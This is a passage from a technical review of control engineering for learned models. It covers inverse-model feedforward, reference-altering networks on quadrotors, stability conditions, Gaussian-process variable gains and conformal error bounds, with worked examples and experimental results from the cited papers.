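$$(K_p^2 + K_d^2\omega^2)\cos\omega T - K_p\omega^2 .$$

With $T = 0$, this reduces to the earlier condition. With gains of (100, 12) and a delay of 20 milliseconds, it turns negative at about 42 radians per second, or just under 7 cycles per second, although the loop is still stable.

### Inverse models that contain their own feedback

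Some engineers freeze the model and use no separate feedback loop at all. In direct inverse control, the model reads the measured state and the desired next state, and returns the command that should lead from one to the other. A plant with a single state shows how this differs from feedforward:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t .$$

Left alone, the state moves 20% further from zero at every step. Suppose the learned model has 1.1 in place of 1.2, and the reference $r$ stays at 1. With a pure feedforward command, $u_t = r_{t+1} - 1.1\,r_t$, a plant that starts exactly on the reference is 2.6 units away after ten steps. Direct inverse control uses $u_t = r_{t+1} - 1.1\,x_t$ and settles at 1.11. The second command equals

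$$u_t = r_{t+1} - 1.1\,r_t + 1.1\,(r_t - x_t),$$

which is the feedforward command plus feedback with a gain of 1.1. The gain is the slope of the learned function, and nobody chose it.

Outside the training data, the network's slope can take any value. If the data end at $x = 1$ and the network levels off there, the feedback gain drops to zero, and with a reference of 1.5 the state diverges. If a fixed gain of 1 replaces the network's own feedback, the plant stays stable, but the state settles at about 2.4, an error of 58%. If the network had continued in a straight line, direct inverse control would have had an error of only 11%.

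Canaday, Pomerance and Gauthier (2020), in *Model-Free Control of Dynamical Systems with Deep Reservoir Computing*, tested direct inverse control on chaotic systems, where small errors grow. They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the output weights are trained. They trained it as an inverse model on pairs of successive measurements from a plant driven by small random inputs. During control, the desired output replaces the second measurement.

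Canaday and colleagues found that a more accurate inverse model did not always give better control. When they enlarged the network on a simulated chaotic equation, the error in reconstructing the input kept falling. The tracking error dropped suddenly at about 30 nodes, when the controller first stabilised the target, and then rose slightly. They improved the tracking by adding a second network, trained on the plant while the first controller was running. On a chaotic electronic circuit, this cut the error from 131.1 to 26.9 millivolts, where the noise level was 13.1 millivolts. The first controller had left a constant offset, as in the one-state example, and the second removed most of it. They give no proof of stability.

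Their result is a reason to be cautious about tests that measure only the command. *A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* includes such a test. Its model was trained on polynomial trajectories and tested on trajectories built from sinusoids, sigmoids and straight lines. It reconstructed the two inputs that produced each trajectory with average errors of 0.34% and 0.41% of the actuators' range. These errors are small, but no controller was running, so the test can't show whether they would add up.

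*Model-free tracking control of complex dynamical trajectories with machine learning* (Zhai, Moradi and colleagues, 2023) used feedback to control a simulated arm with two joints. A 200-node reservoir was trained on random torques, then tested on 15 types of path that were not in the training set, including circles, figures of eight and chaotic curves. The arm followed them accurately. The controller also tolerated moderate noise and changes in the length of the inner link, but its performance deteriorated when the outer link became much longer than the inner one.

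Although these paths were new, training had covered most of the region in which they lay, because Zhai and colleagues started each episode from random joint angles and trained for long enough. They do not compare their controller with a conventional one, arguing that a conventional controller needs new parameters for each trajectory. That claim is too strong, since the elbow's PD gains work for any path slow enough for the loop to follow.

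### Adding a fixed loop to a frozen model

Gilra and Gerstner (2017), in *Non-linear motor control by local learning in spiking neural networks*, ran the same inverse model with and without feedback. Their network imitates neurons that communicate by brief pulses. They trained it for 10,000 simulated seconds on random movements of a two-link arm, froze it, and had the arm draw a diamond and a star. Without feedback the shapes were recognisable, but the arm drew poorly where the elbow had to bend sharply. Gilra and Gerstner suggest that this happened because learning was less accurate near the limits of motion and errors accumulated over time. With feedback at a gain of 3, the drawings improved visibly, though they did not quantify the tracking errors.

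The controller multiplies the difference between the desired and actual states by 3 and feeds it into the network, which turns it into torque, instead of sending the feedback straight to the motors. The correction therefore also depends on the learned function, and would be weakest where that function's output changes least with its input.

*Control Pneumatic Soft Bending Actuator with Feedforward Hysteresis Compensation* (2024) reports tests of a learned inverse model alone, PD control alone and the two together on a pneumatic soft actuator. The actuator has hysteresis, meaning that its angle depends on past pressures as well as the present one. The inverse model alone closely followed sine waves and a frequency sweep, and adding PD feedback made the tracking more accurate. PD control alone left visible hysteresis.

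How much the model contributes depends on how good the feedback is. In *Control Pneumatic Soft Bending Actuator with Online Learning Pneumatic Physical Reservoir Computing* (2025), the first simulations used deliberately low PD gains, and PD control alone could not keep up with the reference. The paper says this may have underrated PD control and reports a second test with better gains, in which all the controllers improved, including the one with the learned model. This separates the effect of the gains from that of the model, but the model kept learning during the runs, so the test does not show how feedback affects a frozen model on unfamiliar movements.

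Feedback may also be necessary for training to succeed on a real machine. In *High-Precision and High-Efficiency Trajectory Tracking for Excavators Based on Closed-Loop Dynamics* (2025), a PD controller alone had a mean tracking error of 5.15°, and a policy trained on the machine with its PD loop running reduced this to 1.30°. A policy trained the same way without the loop tracked well in simulation but poorly on the real excavator.

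*PACE* comes closer to fully separating changed dynamics from commands beyond the training range, because it tests them in separate experiments, with and without an added compensator. But its learned part is a walking policy, not an inverse model.

### Past the end of the training range

*Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control with input-to-state stability guarantees* provides the clearest test of how distance from the training data affects the model. The experiments used an industrial linear motor that once positioned parts of a lithography machine. A fixed feedback controller ran throughout, so the results show how much of the model's error remains despite feedback. The training data came from 146 seconds of motion between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, at speeds up to 0.15 metres per second.

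The paper compares three kinds of feedforward. A physical model with three constants, for mass and two types of friction, misses the way friction varies along the track. A plain neural network learns that variation but behaves badly outside the data. The third kind adds a network to the physical model:

$$\tau = f_{\text{phys}} + f_{\text{net}} .$$

The sum of the physical model's and the network's outputs does not extrapolate well by itself either, because ordinary training does not constrain the network's output where there are no data. The remedy is to add a training penalty on any difference between the combined command and the physical model's command at selected points. An algorithm selects them by repeatedly finding the point in the intended operating range that is furthest from all existing samples and adding it to a list. These points need no measurements because the physical model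 supplies the target.

The experiments varied the reference's end position, speed and acceleration one at a time, for a total of 17 references. On most of them, the combined model had less than half the physical model's mean error. When the motor travelled to 0.15 metres, beyond the training range, the tracking error grew for the plain network and the combined model without the penalty, but not for the physical model or the combined model with the penalty. A force error that varies along the track keeps changing while the motor moves, so the feedback controller's integral term cannot remove it completely.

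All the network-based controllers also lost accuracy at low accelerations, although the positions and speeds were not unusual. The position sensor has a finite resolution, so the accelerations calculated from its readings came in steps of 0.625 metres per second squared. Two of the test accelerations, 0.25 and 0.5, fell between zero and the first step. A reference can thus be outside the training data in one input but well inside it in all the others.

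The penalty is only as good as the physical model, which is the only source of information at the added points. If friction rose sharply beyond 0.1 metres, the combined model would be as wrong there as the physical one, and the feedback would have to compensate for the error.

The stability guarantee in the paper's title applies to feedforward controllers that take their own past commands as inputs. In the simplest case, the controller's physical part carries half of the previous command into the next one, and the guarantee requires that any change in the previous command change the network's output by less than half as much. A bounded reference then produces a bounded command, though that command may still be wrong. The linear motor's feedforward doesn't need the guarantee because it doesn't use past commands.

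On a simulated plant whose exact inverse is unstable, feedback alone left a typical error of 6.7 millimetres. The best linear feedforward cut this to 0.38 millimetres, and the best combined model cut it to 0.07. The test used the same reference as the training, so these figures measure the benefit only on a familiar movement.

### Levitation without a fixed loop

*End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) describes a learned controller that had no fixed feedback loop and did not fail quickly on an unstable plant. This suggests that a fixed loop is not indispensable outside the training data. The plant is a square plate that floats a few millimetres above a tile of 24 electromagnetic coils and cannot hover without active control. A recurrent network reads 50 magnetic sensors and the desired pose, and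 sets the coil currents 4,000 times a second.

The network learned to imitate the manufacturer's controller from 11,000 lift-offs. Plain imitation failed because small errors compounded. Recordings of the manufacturer's controller recovering from repeated disturbances were then added to the data. In the final training set, the plate turned by at most 4° about the vertical axis, or 4.8° with the disturbances. Given a target of 8°, the network held the plate steady at 12.8°, more than 2.5 times the largest angle in training. It also carried loads of up to 325 grams, although the training set included no loads.

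The plate was stable but 4.8° from its intended angle. Even on a random trajectory that stayed closer to the training poses, the network's typical error in this angle was 0.134°, against 0.020° for the manufacturer's controller. Hartmann and colleagues recorded the steady errors at many poses and trained a second network to shift the reference to compensate, which reduced the typical error to 0.035°. In one horizontal direction, the original network was more accurate than the controller it was trained to imitate, even before this correction.

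The experiment removes the fixed loop, but the network still provides feedback because it reads the sensors at every step, and it learned how to push the plate back from recoveries in its training data. Its feedback gain is the slope of a learned function, as in the one-state example, and at 12.8° that slope evidently still had the right sign. Hartmann and colleagues have no formal guarantee that the sign would be right elsewhere. Of the three regularisation strengths they tried in training, only one produced a network that consistently followed new trajectories without losing control of the plate.

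## Is it safer to let the learned part change only the reference?

The second network on the magnetic levitation rig only shifted the reference. Starting in 2016, a group at the University of Toronto developed this idea on quadrotors, drones with four rotors, whose conventional feedback loops were already stable. The group argued that the loop then keeps the drone stable and the network only has to improve tracking. This is true if the network takes only the desired trajectory as input. The group's first networks also used the drone's measured state, so the argument needs an extra condition for them.

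### What the network has to learn

Treat the drone and its feedback loop as a single system, with the reference $u$ as its input, the position $y$ as its output and an internal state $x$. If the system is linear, it obeys

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t), \qquad y(t) = cx(t),$$

where $t$ counts time steps. One step later the output is $cAx(t) + cb\,u(t)$, so if $cb = 0$, the reference has had no effect yet. The relative degree $r$ is the smallest whole number for which $cA^{r-1}b$ is not zero. It is the number of steps between a change in the reference and the first change in the output. After $r$ steps,

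$$y(t+r) = cA^r x(t) + cA^{r-1}b\,u(t).$$

Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig (2017), in *Design of Deep Neural Networks as Add-on Blocks*, set the left-hand side equal to the desired output $y_d(t+r)$ and solve for the reference:

$$u(t) = \frac{y_d(t+r) - cA^r x(t)}{cA^{r-1}b}.$$

This is the exact inverse of the loop, and the network has to approximate it from flight data. Its only inputs are the current state and the desired output $r$ steps ahead.

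For example, the loop $y(t+1) = 0.8\,y(t) + 0.2\,u(t)$ closes a fifth of the gap to its reference at each step, so 11% of the initial gap remains after ten steps. Its relative degree is 1 and its inverse is $u(t) = 5y_d(t+1) - 4y(t)$. To move the output from 0 to 1, the inverse sends a reference of 5 for one step and 1 after that, and the output reaches 1 in a single step.

The formula explains a result that Li and colleagues found by trial and error. When their network received only the current desired state, it raised the drone's error on one path from 0.434 to 0.758 metres. When it received the desired states 0.6 and 0.9 seconds ahead, the error fell to 0.193 metres. Zhou and colleagues later measured a horizontal relative degree of four network steps, or about 0.6 seconds, so without look-ahead the network's target was a position that the reference could no longer affect. Choosing the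 inputs with the formula reduced their number from 36 to 12, and the average improvement over five paths stayed at about 45%.

### Thirty hand-drawn paths

Li and colleagues flew a commercial drone whose built-in attitude controller they could not modify. Their baseline, a PD controller with a nonlinear transformation, sent tilt and climb commands to the drone. For training, the drone followed a 400-second path that swung sinusoidally in all three directions, with swings growing to 2 metres. Four such flights supplied about 10,000 samples. The drone then flew 30 hand-drawn paths with and without the network, which reduced the typical tracking error by 43% on average.

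None of the 30 paths was in the training set, but all were gentler than the training flights. Their speed was at most 0.6 metres per second and their acceleration at most 2 metres per second squared, compared with 1.5 and 4 in training.

In *Deep neural networks as add-on modules for enhancing robot performance*, Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig (2020) repeated the test and measured reductions of 49% with the original inputs and 54% with the 12 chosen by the formula. They also flew one path at top speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second. The average error was 0.35 metres for the baseline and 0.14 metres with the 12-input network, but these speeds were also below the training maximum. They acknowledge that engineers cannot know whether the training data are sufficient until they test the network on the physical machine.

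Flying in a new place matters less than flying at a new speed, because the network receives positions relative to the drone. A path ten metres to the left produces the same inputs. With relative positions, the network needed about a fifteenth of the data to match the best result without them. Using relative positions requires a baseline loop that settles on a constant reference. When Zhou and colleagues halved the vertical reference before it reached the loop, the network corrected only part of the resulting height error.

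### When the network reads the measured state

A network that reads only the desired trajectory cannot destabilise the loop. If the network's function is continuous, a bounded trajectory produces a bounded reference, and a stable loop responds to a bounded reference with bounded motion. *An Inversion-Based Learning Approach for Improving Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Robots* proves this for linear and nonlinear loops, however inaccurate the network is. In the one-state loop, an output that starts between −3 and 3 stays in that range as long as the reference does.

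A state input closes a second loop, so this proof no longer applies. In 2017 Zhou and colleagues still described stability and performance as decoupled for networks with this input. In 2020 they wrote that the state input requires a separate stability analysis.

In the one-state loop, suppose the network has learned $u(t) = 5y_d(t+1) + s\,y(t)$, where the correct slope $s$ is −4. Then

$$y(t+1) = (0.8 + 0.2s)\,y(t) + y_d(t+1),$$

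which is stable only for slopes between −9 and 1. With $s = 1.5$, any deviation grows by 10% per step, although the loop beneath the network is stable by itself.

Zhou and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for stability in their 2020 paper. Let $L_1$ limit how large the state can become per unit of reference, and let $L_4$ limit how strongly the network's output depends on the state. Apart from constant terms,

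$$|u| \le L_4|x| + L_5|y_d| \quad\text{and}\quad |x| \le L_1|u| ,$$

where $L_5$ is the corresponding limit for the desired trajectory. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives a finite bound on the state if $L_1L_4 < 1$. This is a small-gain condition, and it has the advantage of covering inputs outside the training data, because a network with ordinary activation functions has a limited slope everywhere.

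The condition is also very conservative. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as requiring a small fitting error, but $L_4$ limits the network's response to the state, whether or not that response is correct. In the one-state loop, $L_1$ is 1 and the exact inverse has $L_4 = 4$, so even a perfect network violates the condition.

### Why the network runs more slowly

Li and colleagues chose a tenfold difference in update rates between the two loops. In the one-state example, if the network updates the reference only every tenth step, the feedback loop covers 89% of the distance to its reference between updates, so the exact inverse hardly depends on the measured position.

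| | Update at every step | Update at every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slope $s$ | −4 | −0.12 |
| Slopes that keep the loop stable | −9 to 1 | −1.24 to 1 |
| Share of a constant disturbance's effect that remains | 20% | 89% |

With slow updates, an accurate network satisfies the small-gain condition easily. But a slope above 1 destabilises the loop at either rate, so the condition is still needed. Slow updates also remove most of the benefit of reading the state. If a steady wind would push the loop 1 metre off its reference, the fast network reduces this error to 0.2 metres, and the slow one only to 0.89 metres. A network without the state input does not reduce it at all.

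The state input was still useful on the real drone, where the network updated 7 times a second. In a test on one path, the network reduced the error by 59.9% with the measured state and by 35.6% when Li and colleagues replaced it with the previous desired state. The drone's two loops are also less separate than their update rates suggest, since its horizontal position takes four network updates to respond. The flights were stable, but the tenfold difference in rates does not guarantee stability.

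### Plants with unstable inverses

For linear loops, Zhou and colleagues also derive an inverse that needs no state measurement and reads its own past outputs instead. An error in one reference then carries over into the next. Whether it fades depends on the plant. Take a loop that first responds in the wrong direction:

$$y(t+1) = 6u(t-1) - 5u(t).$$

When the reference steps from 0 to 1, the output first drops to −5 and then settles at 1. Its exact inverse is

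$$u(t) = 1.2\,u(t-1) - 0.2\,y_d(t+1).$$

The factor of 1.2 is a pole of the inverse and a zero of the loop. Any error in the reference grows by this factor at every step, and by a factor of about 9,100 in 50 steps. At 7 updates a second, an error of 1 millimetre would grow to 9 metres in about seven seconds.

Engineers call a plant non-minimum-phase if its inverse is unstable. The instability comes from the plant's zero dynamics, the internal motion that remains when the reference holds the output at exactly zero. In the example, a reference that grows by 20% per step keeps the output at zero indefinitely while the internal state grows without limit. Some aircraft, flexible robot arms and disk drives have unstable inverses, and a high sampling rate can make the inverse unstable in a robot that otherwise seems to pose no problem.

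Letting the network read the state does not solve the problem. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, a state-reading network raised the error from 2.0 to 4.6 on a loop with a zero at 1.2. On a loop with the same internal dynamics but a stable inverse, it reduced the error from 1.0 to 0.000025. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues saw a similar failure with a zero at only 1.002. The network reproduced the formula closely, but the formula itself produced an unbounded output because the computer's rounding errors grew.

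*An Inversion-Based Learning Approach for Improving Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Robots* avoids the growth by giving up the exact inverse. In the example, the method begins by solving the loop's equation for the older of the two references:

$$u(t) = \tfrac16\,y_d(t+2) + \tfrac56\,u(t+1).$$

The next reference is not yet known, but if the steps are short, it nearly equals the current one. Replacing $u(t+1)$ with $u(t)$ gives $u(t) = y_d(t+2)$, which contains no past outputs or state. The remaining tracking error is five times the change in the desired output per step, so the method suits slow motions. With a zero at 1.002, the error would be 500 times that change.

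The designer doesn't need to know the equation. The designer gives the network the current desired output and the next $n$, where $n$ is the number of states in the loop, and training finds the best function of these inputs. Leaving out past desired outputs keeps the network from learning the unstable part.

To test the method, the Toronto group added an artificial zero at 1.2 to a quadrotor's vertical control. On one hand-drawn path, the learned approximate inverse reduced the vertical error by 62%. A network trained as an exact inverse made the drone oscillate and increased the error by 25%, while an approximate inverse computed from a linear model reduced the error by only 2%. Over ten hand-drawn paths, the learned approximate inverse reduced the error in all three dimensions by 60% on average. It did equally well on the unmodified drone, so giving up the exact inverse did not noticeably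 reduce accuracy there.

Stability also depended on the network's inputs in a simulation of a cart balancing a pendulum. The network reduced the tracking error by 47% to 87% when it received only desired positions, but the system quickly became unstable when the network also received a single past reference.

### References outside the training set

If a network takes only the desired trajectory as input, its stability proof still applies when that trajectory leaves the training set. But the proof guarantees only that the motion stays bounded if the reference is bounded, even when the reference is wrong. Suppose the desired height is 2 metres and the network, which was never trained at the required speed, outputs a reference height of −1 metre. A feedback loop that tracks this reference well will fly the drone into the floor, and this is consistent with the proof because the motion is still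 bounded.

The proof also depends on the loop staying stable for every bounded reference. A real drone has limited thrust and tilt, so a reference that jumps by several metres can take the drone outside the conditions the engineers designed the loop for.

Limiting the network's correction deals with much of this. If the reference may differ from the desired position by at most 0.3 metres, the network can move the output of the one-state loop at most 0.3 metres from where it would have been without the correction. This holds even if the network reads the state, because the correction stays bounded whatever the state does. But the limit also prevents large corrections that would have been right. In the one-state loop, for example, the exact inverse needs a reference of 5 to move the output by 1.

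A learned inverse inside the loop has no such simple safeguard. In *Towards Improving the Performance of the RNN-based Inversion Model*, Xie and Ren (2020) place a recurrent network directly before a piezoelectric actuator, a device for very precise positioning. A conventional predictive controller around both corrects for slow changes that the network misses. Their stability analysis models the network and actuator together as a linear system and treats the remaining mismatch as a disturbance. This is reasonable where the network has made the actuator behave almost linearly, but outside the training data the mismatch may grow with the motion and invalidate the analysis.

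### Limiting the slope and learning in flight

The small-gain condition is useful only if the designer knows how sharply the network responds to changes in its input, which is hard to compute for an ordinary network. Zhou, Pereida and colleagues therefore build a limit on this response into the network in *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021). They constrain the weights so that no layer amplifies a change in its input, and use an activation function that only sorts its inputs. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which the designer multiplies by a chosen $L$.

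Their network adjusts the acceleration command sent to a quadrotor's built-in controller and keeps learning in flight. If the drone's state grows by at most $\gamma$ per unit of command, the state stays bounded for any weights as long as $L < 1/\gamma$. In simulation, an ordinary network became unstable at high learning rates, but the limited one remained stable at every rate tried.

Zhou and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.68 from sinusoidal test flights, which allows an $L$ of up to 1.47. They set $L$ to 0.8, so the guarantee would still hold if $\gamma$ rose to 1.25. If damage or a new load raised $\gamma$ further, the guarantee would no longer apply.

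With the network, the drone balanced a pendulum while hovering, and its typical position error was 0.08 metres. The baseline controller could not balance the pendulum. When the drone flew a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres, the pendulum stayed up, but the drone's typical position error was 0.27 metres, more than if it had stayed at the centre, probably because it lagged behind its target position. The theorem does not cover the whole experiment, because a separate controller for the pendulum closes another loop around the network. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of the network's errors on that loop to future work.

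Learning in flight can also help when the plant differs from the one in training. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Robots with Similar Dynamics for High-Accuracy Impromptu Trajectory Tracking* (2019), Zhou, Sarabakha, Kayacan and colleagues move a learned inverse from one quadrotor to another and train a second module in flight to predict its errors. Their stability analysis depends on how similar the two drones are. In *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots* (2020), Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig estimate this similarity before the transfer and refit a correction to the latest 50 data points at every time step. A source drone chosen by similarity improved performance by 62% over a poorly chosen one.

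The same problem arises when a network trained in simulation is used on a real machine. *Industrial Robot Trajectory Tracking Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) reports that such networks improved tracking less on a real industrial arm than in the simulator, and that further training on the arm closed most of the gap.

The publication list of Toronto's Dynamic Systems Lab, *Deep Neural Networks and Foundation Models for Robotics*, includes no reference-altering design newer than the Lipschitz network. More recent drone research adapts other parts of the controller. In *Online ResNet-Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Target Tracking* (2025), a network that learns in flight sends acceleration commands at 50 Hz to a fixed autopilot loop running at 400 Hz. Over six minutes outdoors, its tracking error was 8.75% lower than a PD controller's. *TACO* (2025) uses a learned model to predict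 how well different feedback gains would track the upcoming trajectory.

*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) updates the learned model inside a predictive controller, which plans commands by simulating their effects. With 350 grams of extra load, a 35% increase, the adapting drone reached its reference height of 1 metre within about seven seconds, while the same controller without adaptation stayed below it. Adaptation reduced the position error by 21% on a figure of eight and 26% on a circle. The controller also included a conventional feedback method meant for robustness, but this apparently could not remove the height error without the updated model.

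## Can the wrapper tell when the learned model should not be trusted?

The fixed loops described so far treat a learned model the same way whether or not there are training data near the current state and command. With an estimate of the model's error there, a wrapper could raise its gains, keep further from obstacles or switch to another controller before the tracking error grew. Engineers can get this estimate from a model that computes its own uncertainty, or by measuring a finished model's errors on data held back from training.

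### A prediction and its uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a method of fitting a function to data that returns both a prediction and a variance for every input. The engineer chooses a covariance function $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the function and $\ell$ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Given noisy measurements $y$, the prediction and variance at a new input $x$ are

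$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x .$$

$K$ contains the covariances between the training inputs, $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the only measurement is a noise-free value of 2 at $x = 0$, and $s$ and $\ell$ are both 1. The formulas then reduce to $\mu = 2k(x,0)$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - k(x,0)^2$.

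| Distance from the measurement | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to zero and the standard deviation levels off at 1, even if the true function keeps growing.

*Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Lagrangian Systems* (Beckers, Umlauft and colleagues, 2018) describes the variance as a measure of the model's fidelity based on the distance to the training data. The main weakness of this measure is that, once the engineer has fixed the covariance function, it depends only on where the measurements were taken, since $y$ does not appear in its formula. The variance therefore rises for unfamiliar states and commands but not when the plant changes. If somebody bolts the 0.4 kg tool to the elbow, a Gaussian process trained without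 it is wrong by 2 newton-metres in the level position but returns the same small variance as before. An angle sensor that reads 5° too high doesn't raise the variance either, as long as the false angle lies among the training data.

### Raising the gains away from the data

Beckers, Kulić and Hirche (2018), in *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems*, use the variance to set the feedback gains. They start from a rough physical model of a robot arm and train a Gaussian process on the difference between the measured torque and the torque that the physical model predicts. With $e = q_d - q$, their control law is

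$$\tau = \hat H(q)\ddot q_d + \hat C(q,\dot q)\dot q_d + \hat g(q) + \mu(\ddot q,\dot q,q) + K_d(\Sigma_d)\,\dot e + K_p(\Sigma_p)\,e .$$

The first three terms come from the physical model and cover inertia, velocity-dependent forces and gravity. The fourth, $\mu$, is the Gaussian process's prediction. The last two are ordinary PD feedback, except that the gains rise with the variances $\Sigma_d$ and $\Sigma_p$. Far from the data, $\mu$ fades to zero, leaving the physical model and a stiffer feedback loop.

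In the one-state plant from earlier, a model error of at most $\delta$ leaves a tracking error of at most $\delta/k$. Keeping the tracking error within 0.1 therefore requires a gain of 5 where $\delta$ is 0.5, and a gain of 50 where $\delta$ is 5. A fixed gain of 50 would be enough in both places, but it would multiply sensor noise by 50 everywhere, so noise of 0.01 in the measured state would shake the command by 0.5, compared with 0.05 at a gain of 5. Beckers and colleagues add that low gains keep the motors away from their limits and make contact with people safer. The machine's delay and motor limits restrict how far the scheme can raise a gain.

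The two gains use different variances. $K_p$ depends only on position, so for a fixed target the proportional term acts like a spring that returns all the energy it stores. The stability proof relies on this property. $K_d$ depends on position and velocity. Neither gain depends on acceleration, so a reference with familiar positions and velocities but an unfamiliar acceleration does not raise them. The linear motor described earlier lost accuracy on such references.

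### What the error bound assumes

The guarantee has two steps. The first bounds the model error. For a single joint with $m$ training samples, the error satisfies

$$|\mu - \tilde\tau| \le \beta\sigma, \qquad \beta^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma\ln^3\!\left(\frac{m+1}{1-p}\right),$$

throughout a bounded region of positions, velocities and accelerations, with probability at least $p$. Here $\tilde\tau$ is the torque that the physical model misses, and $\gamma$ measures how much information $m+1$ samples could provide about it. $B$ is the norm of $\tilde\tau$ with respect to the covariance function, a measure of its size and roughness that Beckers and colleagues compare to a Lipschitz constant.

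The second step bounds the tracking error. With probability at least $p$, the position and velocity errors together shrink exponentially to within a radius $r$ and stay there. The radius is proportional to the largest value of $\beta\sigma$ in the region.

These bounds can be very loose. With 576 samples and a probability of 90%, $\beta$ would be about 440 even if $\gamma$ were only 1 and $B$ were zero. A standard deviation of 0.1 newton-metres would then give an error bound of 44 newton-metres, 15 times the torque gravity exerts on the level elbow. In their simulations, Beckers and colleagues chose the gain functions by hand instead of deriving them from this bound.

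The radius also doesn't reflect any benefit from raising the gains where the model is uncertain, which is the idea behind the controller. Its formula combines the largest model error and the lowest gains found anywhere in the region, and the radius grows with the upper limits on the gains. Gains fixed at their lower limits would therefore have a smaller radius than gains that rise where the model is uncertain. The theorem shows that varying the gains is safe, but not that it improves tracking.

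The guarantee requires the unknown torque to be a continuous function of position, velocity and acceleration, with no direct dependence on time. This excludes a tool attached after training and, strictly speaking, dry friction, which jumps when a joint reverses, although Beckers and colleagues list dry friction among the effects they cover. The norm $B$ must also be finite, and calculating the bound requires a number for it. Some covariance functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, which is why Beckers and colleagues consider a finite norm an unrestrictive assumption, but a function that can be approximated this closely can still have an infinite norm. They note that the model error is then still bounded for many covariance functions, though perhaps more loosely.

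Outside the data, the error bound depends mostly on $B$. With a squared exponential kernel, no function of norm $B$ can exceed $Bs$ anywhere, so the bound there restates the engineer's assumption about the function's size, which the data do not test in that region. The proof also chooses its region after concluding that the state is bounded, although that conclusion relies on the error bound inside the region. To fix this, the proof needs a margin argument like the one for the one-state plant.

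### Gains that rose from 7 to 9

Beckers and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated two-joint arm. The physical model's masses and lengths were wrong by 10%, and an invented function added further unknown torques. The Gaussian process learned the difference between the model and the arm from 576 samples. The desired motion was sinusoidal and left the training region at times.

| Controller | Proportional gain | Derivative gain | Largest position error |
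|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model, fixed gains | 10 | 10 | 0.242 |
| With Gaussian process, fixed gains | 7.01 | 6.06 | 0.107 |
| With Gaussian process, variable gains | 7.01–9.38 | 6.06–9.38 | 0.082 |

The learned model reduced the largest error by 56%, despite lower gains, and the variable gains reduced it by a further 23%. No test combined the Gaussian process with both gains fixed at 9.38, so the results do not show how much accuracy the variable gains lose to reduce noise. In another simulation, of 30 random one-joint systems, the controller always had a smaller maximum error than a conventional one with gains of 100. But the motion stayed inside the training area and the gains hardly changed, so that result is due to the learned model.

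Giacomuzzo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators*, object that the variable-gain law is not guaranteed to stabilise the error dynamics. The 2018 theorem guarantees that the tracking error stays bounded, but not that it goes to zero. Their controller keeps the gains fixed and adds a torque of size $\rho$ that always opposes the tracking error. They use the variance to set $\rho$ larger than the remaining model error. If the model error is at most 2 newton-metres and $\rho$ is 2.5, the added torque exceeds it by at least half a newton-metre, whichever way the joint is off target, and the tracking error goes to zero.

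The proof gives a guarantee that holds with high probability under the same kind of assumption about the norm, and it also assumes that the robot's motion stays in a bounded region. The added torque reverses abruptly whenever the error changes sign. A motor with any delay cannot follow these reversals exactly, so a real joint would tend to chatter around its target. The tests were simulations of a two-joint arm.

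### A bound from 99 calibration errors

Neural networks don't come with a variance like this one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds the error of any model using only its errors on data held back from training.

Suppose an engineer has 99 such calibration errors and wants a bound on the next error that holds with 90% probability. The bound is the 90th smallest of the 99. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the bound with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with $n$ calibration errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. This holds for any plant, network or shape of error distribution. With too few calibration errors, however, the method returns no finite bound. For 99.9% coverage,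 for example, the required rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors.

The 90% is an average over all the situations the source produces. If one motion in twenty is fast, and the model is badly wrong on every fast motion, the bound can fail on all of them and still hold for 90% of motions overall.

### A certificate for learned feedforward

*Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (Altiner, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) turns a conformal bound on a model's error into a bound on the tracking error. The plant repeats a periodic motion. A network $\hat F$ learns how the plant $F$ converts the frequency components of a command $U$ into those of the resulting motion. The feedforward command for a desired motion $Y_d$ is $\hat F^{-1}(Y_d)$.

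Inverting an ordinary network requires a search that may stop at a poor solution and add an unknown error. Altiner and colleagues use a network built from layers of the form $U + cG(U)$, where the learned part $cG$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Such a layer is always invertible, and a simple repeated calculation converges to the inverse.

Let $U^*$ be the ideal command, which makes the real plant produce $Y_d$ exactly. The tracking error then satisfies

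$$\|Y - Y_d\| \le L_F\,L_{\hat F^{-1}}\,\|F(U^*) - \hat F(U^*)\| .$$

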